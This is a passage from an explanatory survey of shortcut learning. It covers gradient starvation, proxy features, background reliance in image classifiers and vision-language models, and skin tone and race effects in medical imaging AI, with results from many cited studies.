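When the groups balance, the pull towards the core feature is less than a fifth of what it was at the start, because the proxy already gives the right answers for the majority. With no minority, the pull would be 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones.

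In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) give a general definition of starvation, in which feature i starves feature j if making i stronger would reduce the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, in networks wide enough to behave like a linear function of their parameters. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability.

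Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to fit between them. Now the network used almost only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding standard regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

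*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The loss curves more steeply along parameter directions that handle syntax than along those that handle meaning, so the gradient points mostly along the syntax directions and the network learns meaning much more slowly. The argument assumes the network has about as much left to learn about syntax as about meaning.

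### Teaching or memorising

The minority examples' pull can strengthen the core feature, which helps with all of them at once. But a network can also correct them one by one, using details unique to each picture. If it memorises them to a margin of +4, their combined weight falls from 0.049 to 0.0009, and the pull towards the core feature falls from 0.066 to 0.018.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares training on artificial data with and without details unique to each example. Without these details, the model learned the proxy first, then shifted to the core feature and classified new minority examples perfectly. When the details were present, the model kept the proxy and memorised the exceptions.

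*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small set of neurons accounted for much of the networks' accuracy on minority training examples but had little effect on majority examples. The networks still did poorly on new minority examples. High training accuracy in every group is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the core feature.

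### A proof for a small network

A network can also come to rely on a proxy without memorising anything. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network that gets new random examples at every step. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1:

- The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. This rule is called XOR, and neither number reveals anything about the label by itself.
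- The third number is the proxy. It equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, which form the minority.
- The other numbers are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron has a weight for every input and one output weight, and all of these start small and random. Training then goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, training pushes each neuron's weight on the proxy towards the sign of its output weight, until the signs match in every neuron.
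2. Once the signs match, a larger output weight makes the proxy weight grow faster, and the reverse. The proxy weights therefore grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but the proxy has a head start larger by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is almost always the proxy's value.
3. For the rest of training, the majority's large margins slow the growth of the proxy weights. They suppress the growth of the XOR weights even more.

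LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the input length d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. This holds even after roughly as many steps as such a network needs to learn XOR when there is no proxy. But the theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority must become vanishingly rare as d grows, and the result does not cover a minority that stays at 5%.

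For a constant minority share, the evidence comes from simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the proxy weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, but the proxy weights did not disappear. Some neurons responded mainly to the proxy and others mainly to XOR. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported separate groups of neurons like these, and found that networks kept the proxy even after fully learning the core feature.

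The simplified calculation is for one neuron, with λ as the minority group's share of the training data. The neuron's proxy weight settles where the majority and minority groups' pulls on it cancel, at a margin of γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ). Its XOR weight then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ. For a 5% minority, 2λ(1 − λ) is 0.095, which is the pull towards the core feature in the earlier table. The next table applies the formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.05.

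| Minority share | Margin where the proxy settles | Steps until XOR overtakes the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.39 | about 210 |
| 5% | 2.94 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.60 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | about 8,100 |

In this calculation, a rare minority only delays the learning of the core feature, but the delay can be longer than the training run. The step counts are rough because the formula leaves out the other neurons and the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins.

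Networks trained on photographs show a milder version of the same dependence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the proxy. They kept the number of training pictures fixed and varied the share of birds on the "wrong" background. The network correctly classified 84% of new waterbirds on land when that share was 50%, 74% when it was 25%, 46% when it was 5%, and 22% when it was zero. Relying on the background alone would have given about 0%, so even the network trained without any such pictures had learned something about birds. It had already been trained on everyday photographs, an advantage that LaBonte and Muthukumar's network lacked.

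### When the core feature is perfect

If the core feature always matches the label, a network can reach almost zero loss using that feature alone. Relying on a proxy then brings no lasting gain in training, so it's less obvious why that reliance forms.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, begin with a case where it shouldn't. A linear classifier gets two inputs, a core feature equal to the label and a proxy that is usually equal to it, both +1 or −1. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, and their proportions approach those of the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. (The size of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of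 their squares.)

Here, a positive proxy weight lowers the minority's margins and a negative one lowers the majority's. Either way, the core weight must be larger to compensate, so the smallest solution is a core weight of 1 and a proxy weight of 0, however large the majority is.

But training stops long before the weights reach these proportions. In the first steps, all examples have about the same weight, so with a 95% majority the proxy weight grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight. Later steps correct this only slowly because the gradients are shrinking. With a closely related loss, e^−m, the proxy weight levels off at about 1.47 while the core weight grows like the logarithm of training time. When the core weight is 5, the proxy weight is 29% as large. Halving that percentage takes about 150 times as long as reaching it did.

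Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect by including every picture twice, once with the proxy agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing pictures until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifiers can separate the pictures, but networks trained on the set with duplicates relied more on the proxy.

Core features in real data also take many numbers to describe, and this can lead even the max-margin classifier, which keeps its weights as small as possible, to use the proxy. On pictures of digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples takes larger weights. Using the core feature for every example therefore takes larger weights than using the proxy for the majority and the core feature only for the few minority examples.

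Let A be the size of the core weights needed to classify all the examples, and M the size needed for the minority alone. If the proxy is +1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier is provably at least 1 − 2√(M/A) and at most A/M − 1. If M is 4% of A, the proxy weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the proxy then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example that was classified correctly with a margin of 1 is now misclassified.

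Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, got a similar failure when the core feature was a single number. They gave a linear classifier 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each: a core feature equal to the label, a proxy that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. They multiplied the proxy by 10. The classifier got every training example right, but it scored below 40% on a test set where the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

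Because the proxy is multiplied by 10, a proxy weight of 0.1 raises a majority example's margin as much as a core weight of 1 does. The proxy gives the wrong answer for about 100 minority examples, but the classifier can memorise those using the random numbers.

The weights on the random inputs can be set by multiplying each minority example's random numbers by its label and adding up the results across the minority. Each minority example's own numbers then add about 298 units to its margin. For a majority example, the effect averages zero and is typically about 173 units in either direction, which the large margin from the proxy can offset. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the proxy than on the core feature if the minority is small enough, the proxy is large enough and there are enough random inputs. The classifier doesn't need more weights than examples.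 In their experiment, it had 300 weights for 1,000 examples.

### Why some linear models avoid this

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models have little bias towards more available features. Their finding differs from the results above because the classes in their dataset overlap. No classifier can get every example right, so the loss has a single best solution, and its predictions stay the same when a feature is amplified.

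In Puli and colleagues' dataset, many classifiers separate the training examples perfectly, and any of them can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The classifier that training moves towards depends on the size of the weights, and amplifying a feature reduces the weight it needs. The classifier can also use 298 random inputs to memorise examples, whereas Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features. So a linear model can rely too much on an available proxy if it can separate its training data perfectly and has something to memorise.

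### The kernel account

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) doubt that maximising margins is the whole explanation. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. The kernel breaks down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the error in each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, its error falls to 1% of its starting value by the time the other's has fallen to 63%.

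Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on clustered data, with most examples in clusters that share the proxy. The patterns that point towards the big clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They can also keep more influence after training. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and 1 unit from the origin, a cluster containing a fraction π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the spread within clusters.

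Suppose two clusters each hold 47.5% of the data and two others each hold 2.5%. With a spread of 0.5 within each cluster, the weights are 0.49 for a big cluster and 0.05 for a small one. With a spread of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96. The proxy's lasting advantage therefore depends on how much the examples within a cluster vary.

Pezeshki and colleagues, and later Puli and colleagues, proposed losses that stop margins from growing too large. Lim and colleagues prove that, under a strong penalty of this kind, a linear network approaches the squared-error solution, in which the big clusters still have more influence. Puli and colleagues prove that giving every example the same margin removes the proxy entirely in their own dataset, but the core feature in that dataset has no noise. Birds of one class vary a lot between photographs, so Lim and colleagues' assumption seems closer to real pictures.

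### Shortcut saturation

If a network learns the core feature from the minority examples only after it has learned to use the proxy on the majority, a strong proxy might sometimes help it learn the intended rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found this effect in small transformers. The task was to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even, and the proxy was whether the largest number was odd or even. They trained 30 copies of each network and counted how many ever got every example right in a test where the proxy always gave the wrong answer.

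| Share of training examples where the proxy is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The proposed explanation, called shortcut saturation, is that the network learns the proxy so well that gradients from the majority of examples nearly vanish, and gradients from the minority then reorganise the network. In the two-layer networks trained at 90%, the minority's average gradient ended up about 17 times as large as the majority's. In the copies that learned the sum, attention also moved away from the largest number.

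In the one-layer networks, the ratio was 8.8 and the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Since the majority was nine times as large as the minority, the two groups' total gradients nearly cancelled. These networks stayed at this balance point, which is the one shown in the first table.

Chou and Hoang did not test the explanation by intervening on the gradients, and the benefit was often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer copies reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later went back to the proxy. In a harder version of the task, one-layer networks did better than two-layer ones. The proxy also differs from one like ink in images of melanomas. Working out whether the sum is odd includes working out whether the largest number is odd, so learning this proxy may be a step towards the rule, whereas learning to spot ink is not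 a step towards recognising a melanoma.

### Where the proxy sits in the network

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, different neurons handled the proxy and the core feature. If trained image classifiers also separated the two, someone could remove a proxy by deleting its neurons. Le and colleagues looked for such neurons in networks trained on skin images in which colour calibration charts appeared only beside benign lesions. For each neuron in the last layer before the classification, they made a heatmap of the image areas that affected it most and measured how much of the highlighted area was on the chart.

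In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, these scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded consistently to the chart and some to the lesion, while many switched between them from image to image. When the researchers disconnected the neurons that scored above 0.7, the network detected 40% of cancers with a chart beside them, up from 37%. Most of the reliance on the chart must have been elsewhere, perhaps in the neurons that switched.

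They then searched the whole network for connections it did not need when benign images with charts were left out, and pruned it to 80% of its weights. The charts now made little difference to accuracy in either class. However, the network detected only 49% of cancers in images without charts, down from 57%, so some of the connections that handled charts had also helped it recognise cancer.

The separation was even less clear in a vision transformer. Its neurons responded to areas spread across the image and had an average score of 0.23. Some of its attention heads linked patches of the lesion to patches of the chart. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76%, but the average score hardly changed. This suggests that the network still encoded the chart and that retraining mainly changed how it combined the neurons.

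## Image backgrounds

Many kinds of object have a typical background, which often covers more of a photograph than the object does. This makes the background a highly available proxy for the object. Reliance on backgrounds is also easy to study, and researchers have measured it unusually thoroughly, because they can replace the background without changing the object.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

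In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

A few pictures are weak evidence, so the main experiment used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when they detect heat or motion. The researchers trained a network to recognise animals at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations.

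| Pictures | Errors at familiar locations | Errors at new locations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The background reveals which camera took a picture, and each location had its own mix of species. A network could therefore use a familiar rock or bush to help guess the species, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital. But the background probably isn't the only cause, because the error rate also more than doubled at new locations when the researchers trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. Differences in lighting and cameras remain after cropping and may also contribute.

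A well-known example of background reliance is a classifier that was deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

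Researchers tested LIME, their method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions, by showing 27 graduate students ten predictions. These included a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The experiment shows that people can miss a proxy even when they see the mistakes it causes. Because the researchers had arranged the training data, the experiment doesn't measure how often networks rely on snow without such an arrangement.

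### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also built a correlation into their data, to measure how it affects different groups of pictures. They cut birds out of photographs and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and the rest as landbirds. They then pasted each bird onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird got the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the sizes of the four groups:

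| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classified each bird by the background alone would get 95% of these pictures right, but it would mislabel all 240 in the two mismatched groups.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on these pictures. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of it. A network could misclassify all of them and still have an average above 98%.

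The network got every training picture right, including all 56 waterbirds on land. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. This matches the pattern in which a network learns the proxy first and fits the exceptions later.

The 60.0% figure depends on the training details. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same type of network with randomly cropped and flipped pictures, and stopped when accuracy on separate validation pictures was best. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. That accuracy fell to 33.4% when they removed the 240 mismatched pictures from the training set.

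### Backgrounds in ordinary photographs

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied unintended correlations in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle.

Researchers first removed the objects from pictures, for example by covering each one with copies of a strip of the picture's background. Networks trained only on such pictures classified about 40% to 50% of new pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, which gives a clue to the object's size. Networks trained only on objects without backgrounds still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

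Next, the researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Here are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from another picture of its class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

Cutting and pasting accounts for most of the drop from 96.2%, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows, which differ by 6 percentage points. This gap was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine broad classes. Training on 16 times as much data of the same kind raised accuracy but hardly changed the gap.

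A background chosen to mislead the network can cause many more errors than a random one. In a worst-case test, the researchers searched for the most misleading backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found at least one that made the network output the background's class.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on backgrounds alone, but swapping the background tended to hurt them less. The network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy classified 15.7% of the background-only pictures correctly and had a gap of 13.6 points. The network with the highest classified 20.6% correctly and had a gap of 7.8 points. The trend is loose, and the ResNet-50 in the table had the smallest gap despite its middling ImageNet accuracy.

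A network can get better at using backgrounds and still depend on them less if it improves more at recognising objects. Suppose a picture shows a dog on a background that suggests a fish. In a weak network, the dog gives odds of 2 to 1 for "dog" and the background gives 3 to 1 for "fish", so the network answers "fish". In a better network, the background gives 5 to 1 for "fish", but the dog gives 20 to 1 for "dog", so the combined odds are 4 to 1 for "dog".

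### Texture and shape

Texture is also spread over a large area, and a network can often detect it from any small patch of an object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) classify objects by texture or shape. They made pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and networks name the object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50's did 22.1% of the time. The other three networks in the main comparison ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

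Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. The researchers tested a network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct class was still among its top five answers for 70.0% of the photographs. The researchers then repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time in the original test. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

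Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to making networks choose between conflicting cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much worse the networks did. By this measure, CNNs relied mostly on local shape (the shapes of small parts), though newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. The two findings can both be true, because a network may follow texture when the cues conflict and still lose more accuracy when local shapes disappear. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

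### Current vision-language models

Many current systems, such as CLIP, learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it can do a new task without further training. It may still have learned from its training data which objects and backgrounds often appear together.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, older convolutional networks and vision transformers. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original objects. They then used ten trained classifiers to rank the combinations by how much the new object's class differed from the original object's class. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the worst-matched combinations than on the best-matched ones. CLIP followed the same trend as the other models.

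The steady decline in accuracy is an average over many backgrounds. On a minority of them, more often scenes of human environments than of nature, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. The steady decline also depends on how the researchers measured mismatch, because rankings based on the meanings of the class names gave different curves.

In Bersch and colleagues' study, six representative models named the missing object's class from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 classes. But the study used a neural network to fill the holes the objects left, which Xiao and colleagues had avoided because such a network might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. People supervised the filling, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

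Roder and Schweighofer tested several models on Waterbirds without training them on it:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3, an image-segmentation model | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds | 93.6% | 74.9% |

Qwen3-VL, which can reason in words before it answers, did much worse without the instruction to ignore the background. CLIP's low overall score suggests that it also had trouble with the categories themselves. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found that CLIP-like models classify these birds better when they compare each picture with the names of 200 species instead of just "waterbird" and "landbird".

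On pictures of four dog breeds in varied settings, CLIP did much better, with worst-group accuracies of 79.6% to 92.4%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this partly to the many dog pictures in such models' training data. If so, a model's reliance on the background varies with how well it can recognise the object.

The background can also affect a model's confidence, which people might use to decide which pictures to check. Sahoo and colleagues let three models skip the pictures where their top two answers had the closest scores, with a threshold chosen so that they would answer about 80% of the time. Each model answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often on the group of Waterbirds pictures it skipped most than it did overall. Swapping the backgrounds confirmed that they affected the difference between the top two scores, so a bird on a matching background can get a confident answer partly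 because of the background.

Some of the evidence from unaltered photographs is harder to interpret. The CounterAnimal test compares photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common surroundings and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models did significantly worse on the uncommon ones, according to *SwordBench* (2026). However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the background can't be the only reason for the drop, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that a model may also lose accuracy by confusing similar classes.

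Models that answer questions about pictures have similar problems. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. They found photographs with and without each of these things and asked models whether the object was present. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the associated thing was there and 67.6% when it wasn't. Telling models about the misleading cues hardly helped. The 20-point gap is larger than is typical because the researchers picked the most influential cue for each object. Some cues were also other objects rather than backgrounds.

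Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked GPT-5 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and it got all of them right. The researchers then used the same pictures but asked about objects that were present but unexpected, or absent but expected. GPT-5's F1 score, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, fell from 100 to about 61. On a larger set of 2,000 such questions, it scored 78.6, and the best model, Qwen3-VL, scored 79.6. For the larger set, the researchers chose present objects partly for being among the smaller ones in their pictures, so part of the difficulty may be that these objects are hard to see.

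Bersch and colleagues varied the match between object and background directly, so the 9 to 19 points they measured are the best estimate of how much models still depend on backgrounds. None of these tests included a closed model newer than GPT-5, so they don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 depend on backgrounds.

### When context is evidence

Using the background can be sensible. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use context too, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. People also find it harder to recognise things in unexpected surroundings. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on random backgrounds, so that the background was no longer a useful clue, the networks were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

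Other context can be useful in the same way. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of an umbrella, which is reasonable evidence of rain but can lead a model to answer "rainy" when the picture shows sunshine. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and ended up with 124 whose errors they could attribute to some misleading cue. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50.0% of questions about artificial pictures containing these cues. Because the researchers selected cues that had already misled models, these results don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

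The group sizes in Waterbirds show how strong the evidence from a background can be. In the training set, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds have a land background, so a land background multiplies the odds of a landbird by 19. Landbirds are also 3.3 times as common as waterbirds, which brings the odds to about 62 to 1 before looking at the bird. If the appearance of a blurred gull in a forest favors "waterbird" by only 20 to 1, "landbird" is still the better answer for data like this.

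In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the background doesn't help identify the bird. A model that still multiplies the odds by 19 will make mistakes it could have avoided by looking only at the bird. Using context becomes an error when a model gives it more weight than is justified where people use the model. This can happen because the correlation has changed, as it has here, or without any change, as with Hermann and colleagues' bird classifier.

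A model can give the background the correct weight overall and still be unsuited to a particular purpose. A biologist may use camera traps to find out whether a species has spread beyond its usual habitat. A model that takes habitat into account might make fewer errors overall, but it would be more likely to miss the animals the biologist is looking for.

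## Skin tone and race in medical AI

Networks can predict race from chest X-rays and partly recover skin colour from pictures of moles, so medical models may well encode both. It is harder to find out whether the models rely on them when diagnosing disease, and Glocker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was still unclear how to do so. Researchers can test whether a network relies on the background of a bird photo by pasting the same bird onto land and then onto water, and seeing whether the network's answer changes. But they can't easily put the same mole on a different person's skin, and nobody knows what to alter in an X-ray to change the patient's apparent race.

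### Generated pictures of skin

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) looked for the features that five skin-cancer classifiers use, without choosing in advance which features to test. DeepDerm was a reproduction of Esteva and colleagues' network. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps. ModelDerm was an academic classifier from 2018, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC was modeled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

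The study used generated counterfactuals, which are copies of a picture altered so that the classifier's answer changes:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to alter pictures of skin lesions. From each picture it made a version that the classifier called benign and another that it called malignant. They designed the training so that this network would change only things that affected the classifier's output.
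2. They discarded pairs that failed to get the intended answers or that had visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs, which the researchers had randomised and blinded. They said which picture looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and whether it went with the benign or the malignant version.

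The dermatologists compared two generated pictures with each other rather than with the original, so any flaw that the second network added to every picture would not count as a difference.

For every classifier, the most common difference between the two versions of an image was how dark the lesion was. Dermatologists also treat a darker lesion as a warning sign. In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference overall was the skin around the lesion, which was consistently darker in the malignant version. All five classifiers responded to this difference, and it was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin.

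These counts are a rough guide to how much a feature matters. A feature can appear often because it is relevant to many pictures, easy for the second network to change, or easy for dermatologists to notice.

DeGrave and colleagues could check one finding directly. The dermatologists had often noted that one picture in a pair had pinker skin, and software can change a photograph's tint without changing anything else. The researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and ran them through the classifiers again. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. This is good evidence that the method finds features the classifiers use. But the researchers changed the tint of the images, not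 their darkness, so they did not check the result for darker skin this way.

It is also unclear whether the darker skin in the generated pictures represents a darker skin tone, dimmer lighting or a shorter camera exposure. In some pairs, the darkening was limited to an area in shadow or to the skin right next to the lesion, which made the lesion look bigger. Neither looks much like a change of skin tone. In other pairs, the darkening was more even. The network that made the pictures may have mixed these changes together, so the study can't separate them.

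Either explanation would be a problem for patients with dark skin. If the classifiers respond to skin tone, they will tend to give those patients higher malignancy scores. If they respond only to lighting and camera settings, they may still affect patients unevenly, because camera makers have often tuned cameras to reproduce light skin well. Photographing the same patients under different lights would at least test the lighting explanation.

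None of the five classifiers did well on the one test collection known not to overlap with their training data, a set of photographs from Stanford's clinics with varied skin tones. But that set also contains rare diseases, so skin tone may not be the reason. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, a 2024 review, mentions one study of skin lesions that found no clear relationship between skin tone and model performance. Skin tone is also hard to measure. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) points out that the Fitzpatrick scale, which researchers often use, was not meant as a general scale of skin tone.

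### A feature that hardly varied in training

The classifier trained only on light skin responded most to darker skin, which may seem odd. Skin colour was not a useful clue in ISIC 2019, so training would not reward a network for using it, but might not penalise the network for responding to it.

Suppose darkness is measured from 0 to 1, and every lesion fills a fifth of the picture. Harmless moles have a darkness of 0.5 and melanomas 0.8. All the training pictures show light skin, with a darkness of 0.2. One rule averages the darkness of the whole picture, and another subtracts the skin's darkness from the lesion's. Each rule classifies a lesion as malignant if the result is above a cut-off.

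| | Average darkness of the picture | Lesion minus skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless mole on light skin | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Melanoma on light skin | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Cut-off | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Harmless mole on darker skin (0.4) | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Melanoma on darker skin (0.4) | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Both rules classify every training picture correctly. On darker skin, the first labels every lesion malignant and the second labels every lesion benign. No amount of data from light-skinned patients would show which rule a network had learned, or make training favor the safer one. DeGrave and colleagues' results look more like the first rule, though the researchers did not test for it.

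### Chest X-rays

Nobody can yet generate a trustworthy pair of X-rays that differ only in the patient's race, so researchers have mostly compared models that encode race to different degrees. If the models that encode race more strongly also have error rates that differ more between racial groups, they may be using race to make their predictions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. They trained one network for each combination of four tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any abnormality. The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race together.

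The researchers measured encoding with a simple classifier, as Kim and colleagues did. To measure unfairness, they compared how often errors that could delay treatment happened in two groups, such as Black and White patients. For a disease, the error was a missed diagnosis, and for "no abnormality" it was calling a sick patient healthy. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and the gap in errors |
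| --- | --- | --- |
| No abnormality | Age | 0.82 |
| No abnormality | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but judging by the p-values, each covers only about 25 to 35 of the 3,456 networks. Yang and colleagues also caution that a model may encode an attribute without using it to predict disease. Some other difference between the networks, such as how strongly training constrained their weights, could have affected both the encoding and the errors.

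In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues tested whether networks used a patient's age or race as a shortcut by varying how strongly the networks encoded it. They gave each network a second output that predicted the attribute. Strengthening the training signal from this output made the network encode the attribute more, and reversing the signal made the network encode it less. They trained 125 networks for each test and counted the attribute as a shortcut if unfairness rose with encoding.

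| Task | Attribute | Rank correlation between encoding and unfairness | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| The same, with sick patients made 11 years older on average | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| The same, with ages balanced | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, in photographs of skin | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

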